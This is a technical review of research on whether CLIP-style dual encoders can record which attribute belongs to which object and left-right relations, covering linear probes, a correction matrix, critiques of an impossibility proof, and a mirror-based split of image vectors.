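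The evidence that CLIP's actual text encoder is pseudo-optimal is weak. Chen and colleagues measured how well a classifier can separate the vectors of correct captions from those of altered ones, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly). Without training on hard negatives, the scores were 1.06 for swaps, 0.98 for replacements and 1.01 for additions. With such training, they rose to between 1.84 and 1.91. Chen and colleagues take the low scores as a sign of pseudo-optimal encoders. But a score of 1 means that the classifier is correct about three times in four, whereas an encoder blind to the changes would give a score near 0.

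Koishigarina and colleagues' study of CLIP's text vectors provides stronger evidence against complete blindness. Their linear probes, which are simple classifiers, matched attributes to objects with more than 80 per cent accuracy even when the captions described many objects. The text encoder therefore keeps much of the information that the loss would have let it discard.

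## Which colour belongs to which object: can one vector record it?

A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere. CLIP performs near chance at matching such pictures with their captions, and there are two competing explanations. The first is that the vectors record which colour goes with which shape, but cosine similarity misses it. The second is that no set of vectors compared by cosine similarity can record it without losing something more basic. The evidence supports the first explanation, and the published proof of the second has gaps.

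### Reading the pairing from one vector

Koishigarina and colleagues tested CLIP's image vectors and text vectors separately, using three sets of computer-generated pictures with two objects each. CLEVR has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. PUG:SPAR has pairs of animals, with the blue animal always on the left and the red one on the right, so a probe could succeed using position alone. To prevent this, the researchers made a third set, PUG:SPARE, in which any of eight colours can appear in either position.

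They trained one linear probe per object. The probe for cubes takes the vector of a picture that contains a cube, computes a weighted sum of its numbers for each colour and picks the colour with the highest sum. No combination of two coloured objects appeared in both the training and the test pictures, so the probes could not succeed by memorising scenes. In a separate matching test, CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped. The last column of the table gives its accuracy after a correction to the text vectors. All figures are in per cent:

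| Pictures | Probe on image vector | Probe on text vector | Matching by cosine similarity | Matching after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 96 | 100 | 58 | 95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 99 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 95 | 100 | 50 | 94 |

A probe that guessed would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, or 25 per cent on PUG:SPAR, which has four attributes. A vector that recorded which colours are present, but not which object each belongs to, would let a probe do better than guessing by narrowing the answer to two options. On CLEVR, where both objects sometimes have the same colour, such a probe could reach 56 per cent. The actual probes did much better than that.

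The pairing is harder to read from crowded pictures. As the number of objects in CLEVR scenes grew from two to ten, the image probes' accuracy fell from about 90 to about 60 per cent. In another test, a linear classifier had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so the sphere added no new colour or shape to the scene. The classifier was right more than 80 per cent of the time with up to 35 objects, while comparing the same pictures with captions did no better than chance.

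A successful probe shows that the vector records which colour belongs to which object, but training need not have put that information there. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained fresh encoders only to report which colours an input contains, probes still recovered the pairing for 66 per cent of CLEVR images and 85 per cent of captions. *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, by the same three researchers, reports traces of the pairing even in untrained encoders with random weights. The probe in that test had to rank both objects in a scene above every absent one, and it did so for 71 per cent of images and 60 per cent of captions, compared with 96 and 100 per cent for CLIP.

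### Correcting the query with a matrix

If the image encoder records "red cube" along one direction and the text encoder records it along another, cosine similarity misses the match even though both vectors contain it. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this explanation by inserting a matrix A between the two:

$$\text{score}(x,y)=x\cdot(A\,y)$$

Here x is the image vector and y is the text vector. The encoders stay frozen, and A starts as the identity matrix, so at first it changes nothing. Training then adjusts A with the contrastive loss, whose wrong candidates include captions with swapped words. For the large CLIP model used in the table, A has about 590,000 numbers, compared with 428 million in the model itself.

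The matrix raised matching accuracy almost to the level of the probes. On PUG:SPARE, the right caption ranked first among all captions in the set for 90 per cent of the images, up from 6 per cent. The cosine similarity between the weights of the image probes and those of the text probes was between 0.09 and 0.20 without the matrix and between 0.65 and 0.78 with it, so the two encoders had recorded the pairing in different directions. A search system needs to apply the matrix only to the queries and can leave the stored image vectors as they are.

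The results on photographs were weaker. Training the matrix on COCO captions raised accuracy from 63 to 69 per cent on ARO's attribution test and from 63 to 82 per cent on its relation test. Without swapped captions in training, the scores were 64 and 59 per cent, so the matrix had learned almost nothing about pairing. On CLEVR, it reached 95 per cent with or without swapped captions, probably because CLEVR has only 192 combinations of two coloured objects, so an ordinary batch often contains the swapped scene by chance. The correction also lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 56 to 46 per cent.

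### The impossibility proof

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the problem lies in the geometry. They set aside what training achieves and ask whether any placement of unit vectors could meet a list of conditions. Write i(x) for the vector of an image of object x, t(x) for the vector of its name, and x with a subscript a for an object with attribute a. In shortened form, the conditions are:

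1. **Content.** An image of x and y scores higher with the name of x than with the name of an absent object z. Two images of the same object with different attributes are closer to each other than to an image of another object.
2. **Binding.** An image of an object with attribute a scores higher with the word for a than an image of the same object with attribute b. Two scenes with the same objects and attributes in different pairings do not have the same vector, so their cosine similarity is below 1.
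3. **Space.** Scenes that differ in the position of their objects have different vectors, and scenes that share a position or relation are closer to each other than scenes that don't.
4. **Negation.** "No x" is less similar to "x" than to other texts, and two negated texts are more similar to each other than the same texts without the negation.

Kang and colleagues claim that no space can meet any two of these conditions together, but they set out to prove only that a space meeting the first condition cannot meet any of the others. Their proof does not cover whether a space could meet, for example, both the binding and negation conditions.

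The argument about binding has two steps. The first concerns an image of two objects. Its vector should be similar to the vectors of x and y and dissimilar to all others, so the proof looks for the unit vector v that does this best:

$$i(x,y)=\arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\;v\cdot\Big(i(x)+i(y)-\sum_{z\neq x,y}i(z)\Big)$$

The expression in brackets equals 2(i(x) + i(y)) minus the sum of i over all objects. Kang and colleagues assume that this sum is approximately zero. The best v then points in the direction of i(x) + i(y), which gives their superposition lemma that a scene's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors, rescaled to length one.

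The second step adds attributes. Because a red car must stay close to other cars, its vector can only be a small modification of the car vector. It must also move towards the word "red". The proof assumes that it moves exactly in that direction:

$$i(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,i(x)+p\,t(a)$$

Here δ is small, and p is the same for every object that is equally related to the attribute, such as a car and a ball for "red". Adding up the two objects in a scene gives, before rescaling,

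$$i(x_a,y_b)\;\propto\;(1-\delta)\big(i(x)+i(y)\big)+p\,t(a)+q\,t(b)$$

Swapping a and b leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the red car with the black ball has the same vector as the black car with the red ball. This contradicts the binding condition.

### From an inequality to an optimum

The first condition requires only that present objects score higher than absent ones. The superposition lemma instead requires the scene vector to be the best possible one, but a vector can meet the first condition without being the best.

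If the object vectors are at right angles, the rescaled sum of two of them has a similarity of 0.707 to each object in the scene and 0 to any other. A direction that no object uses can record the colour pairing, with a component of 0.1 for one pairing and −0.1 for the other. After rescaling, the similarity to each object falls to 0.704, still far above zero, and the similarity between the two scenes falls from 1 to 0.98. The vectors therefore meet the content condition, and different pairings have different vectors. If the matching captions have the same components, each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other, but only by 0.02.

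The approximation in the lemma is also doubtful. Kang and colleagues justify it by saying that random vectors in many dimensions are spread symmetrically. But M random unit vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so their sum has a length of about √M. With 500 objects that is about 22, far from zero. The sum is zero if the vectors form a regular simplex, in which every pair is equally far apart, and the proof uses this arrangement later when it deals with negation.

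The second step fails for a different reason. It assumes that an attribute adds the same vector to every object, which Kang and colleagues themselves call a "strong assumption". The binding condition requires red things to move towards "red", but it allows a red car and a red ball to differ in other ways. To show that the assumption is harmless, they added random noise to the vectors in a simulation and found that the two scenes still had a similarity of about 1. But random noise is a poor substitute for a component that an encoder could learn for each combination of attribute and object, and the condition only requires a similarity below 1, which a value of about 1 can still satisfy.

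The parts on space and negation also require scores to be the best possible, when right captions only need to score higher than wrong ones. For space, the proof uses three pictures and three captions. The first picture fits all the captions, the second fits captions 1 and 2, and the third fits only caption 3. The proof gives the second picture the component t₁ + t₂ − t₃ and the third −t₁ − t₂ + t₃, because these choices best raise the right scores and lower the wrong ones. The first picture, with t₁ + t₂ + t₃, then cannot be similar to both. But a wrong caption need not score as low as possible. If the second picture has t₁ + t₂ and the third has t₃, with captions at right angles as in the proof, their dot products with the first picture's component are 2 and 1, both positive as required. Every picture still scores higher with its own captions than with the others.

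For negation, the proof concludes that "no chair" must be the exact opposite of "chair". "No chair" and "no penguin" are then no more similar than "chair" and "penguin", which breaks the fourth condition. A direction n shared by all negated texts avoids this:

$$t(\text{no }x)=\frac{n-t(x)}{\sqrt2}$$

If the vectors for the names are at right angles to one another and to n, "no chair" and "no penguin" have a similarity of 0.5, while "chair" and "penguin" have a similarity of 0. "No chair" has a similarity of −0.71 to "chair" and 0 to "penguin". These values satisfy all the inequalities for negation, though Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the inequalities express only a relaxed form of negation.

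A weaker version of Kang and colleagues' claim holds. If training rewards a model only for scoring the contents of a picture as well as possible, the best vector does not record which colour belongs to which object, but better training could reward recording it. Kang and colleagues conclude more strongly that retraining CLIP or transforming its vectors cannot help, and they propose comparing all word and patch vectors through dense similarity maps instead. The correction matrix raised matching accuracy on CLEVR from 58 to 95 per cent, which is evidence against that conclusion. Later papers still repeat the impossibility result without objection, including *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026).

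### Two colours and two shapes

A small example can meet the conditions for content and binding with a much larger margin than 0.02. It starts with a vector that has one coordinate each for red, blue, square and circle. A scene with a red square and a blue circle has a 1 in all four coordinates, and so does a scene with a blue square and a red circle. The query "red square" has a 1 for red and a 1 for square. Its cosine similarity to either scene is 2/(√2 · √4), or 0.71, so a search ranks the two scenes equally.

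Now add one coordinate for each combination of colour and shape, with the same weight as the others:

| | Red | Blue | Square | Circle | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right scene | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Swapped scene | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Query "red square" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The query shares three coordinates with the right scene and two with the swapped one, so the similarities are 3/(√3 · √6) ≈ 0.71 and 2/(√3 · √6) ≈ 0.47. The query "red", which uses only the first coordinate, scores 0.41 with both scenes, while a colour that appears in neither would score 0, so the embeddings still record the contents. The content condition also requires a red square to be closer to a blue square than to any circle, even a red one. The example meets this requirement if the shape coordinates have slightly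 more weight than the colour coordinates.

In this example, each scene is still the sum of its objects, so the superposition lemma holds. But the premise that an attribute adds the same vector to every object is false here, because red adds "red" and "red square" to a square, but "red" and "red circle" to a circle.

With m colours and n shapes, the simple code needs m + n coordinates, while the extended code needs m + n + mn. For eight colours and three shapes, the extended code needs 35 coordinates instead of 11. For 100 attributes and 1,000 kinds of object, it would need 101,100, far more than CLIP's 512. Each further type of attribute multiplies the number of combinations.

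An encoder can avoid this growth by computing the combination vectors with a rule. The rule assigns every colour and every shape a random vector of 512 entries, each +1 or −1, and multiplies a colour vector and a shape vector entry by entry to represent their combination. The product is nearly at right angles to both original vectors and to the other combinations, with typical similarities of about 1/√512, or 0.04. Replacing the coordinates in the example with such vectors keeps the average gap between the right and the swapped scene at 0.24, with a typical random error of about 0.03. All combinations share the same 512 dimensions, and the rule also produces a vector for a combination that never appeared in training.

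### CLIP adds up objects but has no simple rule for making them

CLIP's actual vectors resemble part of this construction. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, the researchers averaged the vectors of all scenes containing a given object, such as a red zebra, and used the average as that object's vector. They then tried to reconstruct each two-object scene by adding two such averages. They did the same with averages for single concepts, such as "red" and "zebra". The quality of the reconstruction is R², the share of the variation between scenes that it explains:

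| Averages added up | Captions | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Whole objects | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Whole objects, averaged separately by position | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Single concepts | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Single concepts, with positions taken into account | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Sums of object vectors describe the scenes well for trained encoders, but explain only 0.47 to 0.69 of the variation for untrained ones. However, single concepts account for most of what the sums explain, particularly in captions. The part of the vector that depends on which colour belongs to which object is small, which helps to explain why cosine similarity hardly changes when the colours are swapped.

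The researchers confirmed the role of the object vectors by subtracting them, which reduced the share of images whose objects a probe could identify from 96 to 1 per cent. Subtracting only the concept vectors left it at 85 per cent. They could also edit a scene's vector by subtracting one object vector and adding another. On CLEVR, the edited vector was always closest to the intended scene if the two original objects differed in both colour and shape. If the objects shared a colour or a shape, it was closest in only 38 per cent of cases, presumably because removing a shared colour from one object also disturbed the other's colour.

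The sum of several object vectors also becomes less similar to each one as more objects are added. If k object vectors at right angles to each other are added and rescaled, the sum has a similarity of 1/√k to each, which is 0.71 for two objects and 0.35 for eight. Kang and colleagues observed such a decline on COCO photographs. Photographs with more than six to eight objects were no more similar to the names of their contents than pictures of random noise were.

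*How can embedding models bind concepts?* examines how CLIP combines "red" and "cube" into "red cube". It trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on scenes made only of combinations missing from the training data. Probes reading the predicted vectors identified the individual colours and shapes correctly for 97 per cent of images and 100 per cent of captions, but the objects for only 17 and 21 per cent respectively. Even with thousands of hidden units, the networks did not learn a rule that carried over to new combinations, and two other kinds of model did no better. This suggests that CLIP represents combinations case by case. If so, there is little reason to expect the image and text encoders to agree on a combination that neither has learned.

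The correction matrix has the same weakness. Its accuracy was only 1.29 per cent on a version of CLEVR in which some colour–shape pairs, such as brown cubes, never appeared in training. Guessing would give about 25 per cent, so the matrix probably biased the results towards familiar pairs. When Koishigarina and colleagues redistributed the scenes so that every pair appeared in training, accuracy rose to 94.3 per cent.

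Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, looked for the cause in individual neurons instead. They showed CLIP 500 simple pictures of coloured shapes and recorded 24,576 neurons in its image encoder. Some neurons responded to several features, and one reacted to circles, squares and the colour pink. Features that shared more neurons also lay closer together in the final vectors, but the researchers call the correlation weak. They also measured how easily CLIP confuses features, which is a different error from attaching the right colour to the wrong shape. Even when features share neurons, the pairing of colour and shape need not be lost, because a probe can read it from many numbers together.

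### Learning the rule from scratch

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* tested whether a dual encoder can learn a general rule at all by training two small transformers of about 20 million parameters each. One encoded scenes of up to two objects, and the other encoded queries for single concepts or whole objects. The inputs were lists of symbols rather than pictures. Each object was a combination of property values, so three properties with 50 possible values each, for example, give 125,000 possible objects. The models saw between 10 and 90 per cent of the objects in training, and the test scenes contained only objects they had never seen.

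With 400 possible objects, the models had to train on about half of them before they could reliably identify new ones. With 2,500 or more, this ability appeared at about 30 per cent. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage rose from 30 to 40 per cent. The models recognised single concepts much earlier. The main findings also held when the scene encoder received actual images of coloured squares with coloured borders, including noisy images and overlapping squares.

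These models show that one vector can support both content and binding. They do not prove that broader data alone would repair CLIP, because their training deliberately included altered objects and objects with swapped attributes as wrong candidates, and CLIP's random batches almost never contain such candidates.

The researchers then compared three formulas for the vectors that the models had learned. The first adds up concept vectors. The second adds a product for each object, so that a red square becomes

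$$u_{\text{red}}+u_{\text{square}}+v_{\text{red}}\odot v_{\text{square}}$$

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The third has a single product across all the concepts in the scene. This can record the pairing only because the vectors v differ between the first and the second object, since a product otherwise comes out the same in any order.

Addition alone identified concepts but not new objects. Both kinds of product worked, and the single product fitted best. Across about 500 models, those that handled new objects well also fitted the product formula well. The formula did not fit CLIP's vectors, and its accuracy at identifying objects stayed near zero. It is somewhat surprising that the single product fitted best, because that term applies to the whole scene and cannot be split into a sum of objects. The rule may therefore require multiplication, though the exact form is still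 unknown.

### The limits that remain

*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) reaches the same answer by proof. It reformulates the requirements of Kang and colleagues as two axioms: an image must score higher with its own caption than with any other caption by a fixed margin, and it must score higher with the names of present objects than with those of absent ones. Vectors that satisfy both exist in as few as 2k dimensions for scenes of k objects, so four dimensions are enough for two objects. At the vector sizes in current use, random codes of +1 and −1 are enough. The result rules out a general theorem that dual encoders cannot bind, though it does not refute the earlier proof line by line, because Lo chose new axioms.

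Instead, Lo places most of the blame on training. For a simplified loss that compares the right caption with one wrong caption at a time, the most a model can gain by recording pairings is

$$(\pi+\pi')\log 2$$

plus a term that is tiny when other captions are easy to reject. Here π is the share of wrong captions that are deliberate swaps, and π′ is the share that happen to use the same words. If the two together come to one in 100,000, the gain is at most 0.000007. A model that systematically prefers the wrong pairing also loses very little, which may be why some models score below chance.

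Another possible obstacle is that a search engine should treat paraphrases alike. "A red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog" use the same words, so a model that places similar wordings close together may do the same with these two. If each caption has a similarity of at least 1 − δ to a neutral list of the four words, each lies within √(2δ) of the list. The captions are then at most 2√(2δ) apart, which is 0.4 for δ = 0.02, and an image's similarity scores with them can differ by no more than that distance. Lo measured the text encoders of 18 models and found that their captions were only 25 to 35 per cent as far apart as the 2√(2δ) limit allows. The encoders could therefore separate the captions much further without making either less similar to the list.

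Nested descriptions are harder. In "a woman with a red umbrella beside a man with a blue hat", the colour belongs to the umbrella and the umbrella to the woman. Lo analysed codes that combine b parts into one vector and repeat this at every level of nesting. Swapping two of the innermost parts changes the similarity by only 2/bᴰ at depth D. With two parts per level, the change is 1 at depth 1, 0.5 at depth 2 and 0.25 at depth 3. In simulations with 512 dimensions, a change had to be at least about 0.44 to be detected reliably, so such a code can resolve only two levels. The proof for a finite number of dimensions relies on one unproved estimate. The limit also applies only to codes of this kind, and an encoder could in principle memorise any finite set of deeper descriptions.

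## Left and right: information lost in pooling or out of the query's reach

A search for "a dog to the left of a sofa" tends to return images with the dog on either side of the sofa. The image vector may not encode which is on the left, or it may encode this in a way that does not affect its similarity to the query's vector.

In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) tested such relations with What's Up, a set of 820 photographs. They kept the camera on a tripod and moved only the objects. Half of the photographs show an object such as a mug or a dog on, under, to the left of or to the right of a table or chair. The other half show one object to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another on a black tabletop. For each photograph, the model chooses between four captions that differ only in the preposition. Left and right are from the viewer's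 perspective.

People chose correctly every time in a sample of 100. Two CLIP models scored 31 and 26 per cent, where guessing would give 25. For opposite pairs, such as the mug on the table and the mug under it, they got both photographs right at most 2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 6.3. A model that always picked the same caption for a given mug and table would score 25 per cent on single photographs and zero on pairs, so CLIP's choice seems to depend very little on where the mug is.

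Only about 10,000 captions in LAION-2B, or 0.0005 per cent, use "to the left of" in its spatial sense. More common wording can help. When one object stood behind another, two OpenCLIP models picked the right caption 52 per cent of the time with "behind" and 67 per cent with "in the background", which is far more common on the web. At least for depth, then, the image vectors held some information that the models did not use when the caption said "behind".

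### Splitting a vector with a mirror

In *Discarded or Unreachable?*, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou distinguish two failures that produce the same near-chance score. In an access failure, the image vector differs between left and right arrangements, but no caption's vector responds to the difference. Fixing this requires a different way of reading the image vector. In a pooling failure, the patch features (the vectors for small regions of the image) contain the arrangement, but the single vector pooled from them does not, so a fix has to go back to the patch features.

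To look for the information in the image vector, they use the fact that a mirror turns a dog on the left of a sofa into a dog on its right. If z(I) is the vector of an image and z(FI) is the vector of the same image flipped horizontally, the vector splits into two parts:

$$z^{+}=\tfrac12\big(z(I)+z(FI)\big),\qquad z^{-}=\tfrac12\big(z(I)-z(FI)\big)$$

Their sum is z(I). Flipping the image leaves z⁺ as it was and reverses the sign of z⁻. For any query vector w, the difference between the two images' scores is therefore

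$$w\cdot z(I)-w\cdot z(FI)=2\,w\cdot z^{-}(I)$$

The part z⁺ cancels out, so only z⁻ can make a photograph and its mirror image score differently against a query. A classifier that uses only z⁺ must give both images the same answer, which is correct for exactly one of them.

The reversing part has a length of only about 0.05 in a vector of length one, so a photograph and its mirror image have a cosine similarity of about 0.995.

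### Present in the vector but out of the caption's reach

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested seven CLIP-style models and three versions of SigLIP 2 on the 206 What's Up photographs in which an object is to the left or right of a piece of furniture. They trained linear probes on some pairs of objects and tested them on others. They also let the two photographs of each pair compete for the same caption, so that a general preference for the word "left" could not help. The table gives the range of accuracies across the ten models, in per cent:

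| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the whole image vector | 65–94 |
| Probe on the reversing part | 77–99 |
| Caption, photograph against its mirror image | 47–51 |
| Best of 22 ordinary phrasings | 48–56 |
| Best direction in the space that captions span | 69–97 |

In the mirror test, some models score one version of a photograph higher regardless of the caption. To adjust for this, the table compares the result for the correct caption with the result for the opposite one.

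For the last row, the researchers looked for the best query vector they could build from the 128 directions that account for about 85 per cent of the content of 20,000 COCO caption vectors. They found a good one for every model, but there may be no real sentence with that vector. The direction from "right" captions to "left" captions was nearly at right angles to the direction that separates the photographs, with a cosine between −0.08 and 0.08.

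They then searched a million captions per model, choosing the best on half of the object pairs and testing it on the other half. Nine of the ten models stayed near chance. On the tenth, ConvNeXt-CLIP, whose image encoder is a convolutional network, the chosen captions scored a median of 68 per cent over 20 repetitions. One of these captions began "somewhat a picture of the the blanket lies on the left-hand side", which is not a query a user would write.

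A formula connects these results. Let Δμ be the difference between the average vectors of the two groups of photographs, Σ the variation within each group and δ the direction that the query tests. If the vectors in each group follow a normal distribution, the expected accuracy is

$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi\left(\frac{\delta\cdot\Delta\mu}{2\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma\,\delta}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If δ is at right angles to Δμ, the numerator is zero and the accuracy is 50 per cent, however well separated the groups are. With the best possible δ, the formula gives 93.5 per cent. Real captions averaged 50.2 per cent, and the formula's predictions for them were off by only 1.6 points on average. It also explains most of the exception. For ConvNeXt-CLIP, the odd caption had a cosine of 0.128 with Δμ, compared with 0.023 for an ordinary phrasing, and the formula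 predicts accuracies of 61.5 and 51.5 per cent.

The evidence for an access failure is therefore strong, but it covers a simple case. In these photographs, the furniture stays in the middle of the frame and only the smaller object moves. A vector that records only which side the smaller object is on contains enough information to answer the question.

### Two objects that trade places

In a second experiment, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou removed this shortcut. They pasted two cut-out objects, A and B, onto a plain background and rotated their arrangement in steps of 90 degrees while keeping the objects upright. A is to the right of B in the first picture, then below it, to its left and above it. The first and third pictures differ only in that A and B have swapped places. They made 300 such sets of four, or 1,200 pictures.

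Probes on the pooled vector distinguished horizontal from vertical arrangements with at least 99.8 per cent accuracy, but they identified which side A was on only 46 to 59 per cent of the time. Across all four arrangements they scored 48 to 51 per cent, as expected if they identified the axis correctly and chose the side at random. More flexible classifiers hardly did better, although they easily detected artificial signals of the same strength that the researchers had added to the vectors. A calculation on the patch features identified the arrangement in 81 to 99 per cent of the pictures. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou conclude that pooling loses the information about sides.

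But their comparison puts the pooled vector at a disadvantage. The probes must predict whether A is to the right of B without being told which object is A, while the calculation on the patch features receives the names of both objects. Even if the vector records perfectly that a cat is on the left and a kettle is on the right, the answer depends on which of them is A. In What's Up, a probe can learn that the question is always about the small object beside the furniture. The pasted pictures offer no such clue unless the A objects differ systematically from the B objects, and the described construction doesn't ensure that they do. The probes could still identify the axis, because it is the same whichever object is A.

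The artificial signals do not settle the question either, because a classifier can find them without knowing which object is A. Captions name the objects, and matching by caption scored 25 to 31 per cent on the four arrangements, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. However, the score would be just as low if the image vector held the positions but the caption could not reach them. A fairer test would train a probe for the position of each kind of object, as Koishigarina and colleagues did for colours. There is some reason to think it would succeed, since *How can embedding models bind concepts?* reconstructed CLIP's image vectors better when it averaged each object separately for each position.

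The results on cluttered photographs have the same weakness. On 1,224 statements about left and right in 1,108 COCO photographs, probes on the pooled vector scored 48 to 53 per cent. On a subset with frequent pairs of objects, the probes scored 48 to 54 per cent and a method that used patch features scored 72 to 75, so the difficulty of the photographs alone does not explain the probes' low scores. But again, only the patch-feature method had information about which two objects each statement was about. A pooling failure is plausible in crowded scenes, where one vector has to summarise many objects, but these experiments do not establish it.

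### Storing positions beside the vector

The repair does not depend on which failure is to blame. The patch features, which many multimodal language models also receive, contain the arrangement in either case. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou use them to compute a second vector for each image that records what is on the left and what is on the right. Each patch j has a horizontal position x between −1 at the left edge and 1 at the right edge, and a feature vector p. The spatial vector is

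$$X_I\;\propto\;\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}x_j\,p_j$$

scaled to length one. Its dot product with the text vector for "dog" weights each patch's position by how well the patch matches "dog". The result is low if the dog is on the left and high if it is on the right. For "A to the left of B", the system takes the product for B and subtracts the product for A.

Four patches in a row show the arithmetic, leaving out the rescaling:

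| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position x | −1 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Match with "dog" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Match with "sofa" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Position times match averages −0.058 for the dog and 0.058 for the sofa. The score for "a dog to the left of a sofa" therefore rises by 0.117, and the score for "a sofa to the left of a dog" falls by the same amount. A second spatial vector handles above and below in the same way.

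The patch features first have to be comparable with text. Passing each patch through the model's final projection does not achieve this, because the last attention layer has already mixed information between patches. With features produced this way, CLIP got only 13 per cent of its answers on What's Up right, so they were mostly reversed. The researchers instead split the model's pooling step into a contribution from each patch, which raised accuracy to 77 per cent without any training.

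The final score is the usual cosine similarity plus β times the spatial terms, where the researchers set the weight β from the spread of scores on unlabelled data. The sum is still one dot product between a longer stored vector and a longer query vector, so an ordinary index can compute it. If a query names no relation, its spatial part is zero and the ranking stays the same.

To test the method, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou built an index of 118,287 COCO photographs. Each query has one correct photograph and up to 20 wrong ones that show the same two kinds of object the other way round. The table gives the ranges over the ten models in per cent:

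| Test | Chance | Cosine similarity | With spatial vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right, beats a reversed photograph | 50 | 51–53 | 81–96 |
| Left/right, ranks first of 21 | 4.8 | 4.5–5.9 | 37–75 |
| Above/below, beats a reversed photograph | 50 | 50–53 | 78–93 |
| Above/below, ranks first of 21 | 4.8 | 3.6–7.3 | 29–61 |

These large gains come from a test that suits the method. The test's labels come from the centres of boxes that annotators drew around the objects, the spatial vector estimates something very similar, and the wrong candidates all contain the right objects. When the correct photograph had to rank first in the whole collection, the success rate rose only from 0.3–1.4 per cent to 1.3–3.7 per cent.

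The extra vectors triple the size of the index, or double it with compression. Building the index took between 21 and 99 minutes per model on one graphics processor. Searching took under a millisecond per query when many queries were processed together, and 3 to 8 milliseconds when a query was processed alone.

Parsing the query is a bigger obstacle. The system has to identify which object is A, which is B and what relation connects them. When a language model rephrased the test queries, a simple parser extracted these three items from only 37 per cent of the left/right queries. Average accuracy at ranking the correct photograph above a reversed one dropped from 87 to 63 per cent, because the system used cosine similarity for the remaining queries.

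The spatial term can also hurt an ordinary search. On COCO captions where the parser found a relation, R@1 fell from 29–53 per cent to 19–30 per cent. Almost all of these captions involved "above" or "below", and some used "over" in a different sense, as in "looking over". But the results were no better for the captions the parser had read correctly. Across a whole collection, the spatial term varies about as much as the gap between the right image and its closest competitor, so it can push the right image down the ranking. The method therefore works better for reordering images that already contain the right objects.

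It also cannot tell several dogs apart, because it assigns one average position to each kind of object. It does not cover "in front of" or the sofa's own left, and it needs the patch features, which a service that returns only final vectors does not provide. An object detector that compares box centres was about as accurate, with 99 per cent on What's Up, but the detector has to run again for each pair of image and query unless the system stores the boxes and labels of everything it might have to find.

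### More captions about left and right

Adding captions that mention left and right did not help CLIP in one experiment, which suggests that the rarity of such captions is not the only problem. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 annotated photographs, varying the share of captions that stated a true relation from none to all. Accuracy on What's Up averaged 50.0 per cent and did not rise with that share. Even when every caption contained a relation, the vectors for "left" and "right" had a cosine similarity of 0.987. Captions with randomly chosen relations gave about the same result as true ones.

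They also placed each photograph in the same batch as its mirror image, with "left" and "right" exchanged in the caption. This should force the model to use the difference, but accuracy was still only 47 to 53 per cent. The model may have memorised the individual pairs, since it processed 29 million examples from a training set of 65,536, or each one about 440 times. Fine-tuning an existing CLIP model in three ways also left accuracy between 48.5 and 51.5 per cent.

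Kamath and colleagues got a similar result in What's Up when they fine-tuned CLIP on four million LAION captions with prepositions and added copies in which the preposition was replaced by its opposite. The model narrowed the choice to the two versions but could not learn which was right, even on the training data.

A dual encoder can nevertheless learn left and right. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained small models on "images" made of a row of ten pixels, with one or two pixels standing for objects. The captions took the form "X is on the left of Y". The models learned the relation with the ordinary contrastive loss and applied it to objects that had appeared only on their own in training. Training on more kinds of object improved this ability, while varying their positions more had little effect.

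In a simplified version of the model, the researchers found how the image encoder distinguished left from right. The encoder forms its summary vector with four attention heads, each of which assigns a weight to every pixel. One head mostly favoured the object on the right, whatever it was, and the others tended to favour the one on the left. The preference came from a term that combines position with content and grows steadily across the image. Removing this term reduced left–right accuracy to nearly 50 per cent.

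These models had much easier data than CLIP. A scene shared its batch with a reversed version about one time in five, because the two-object scenes used 15 kinds of object, with ten images per ordered pair and batches of 50. The models also did not have to recognise anything in a photograph. The experiment shows that the architecture and the loss permit the solution, but the failed attempts on photographs show that relational captions do not reliably produce it.

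### What the text encoder loses

Other researchers attribute the fault to the text encoder. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) took captions built from descriptions of real photographs and replaced one relation, such as changing "a cup is on a table" to "a cup is beneath a table". They trained a probe to identify which of 16 relations the original caption contained, then tested whether it recognised the new relation in the altered caption.

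The probe was right about 99 per cent of the time when given the vectors at the relation's own words, but only 13 per cent of the time when given the vector for the whole text. Guessing would give 6 per cent, and a probe given only word counts reached 43 per cent. The encoder therefore represents the relation but largely loses it when it condenses the text into one vector. That vector preserved colour much better, almost as well as word counts did. Replacing a relation also barely changed the text vector, which had a cosine similarity of 0.992 with the original, compared with 0.943 when a colour was replaced.

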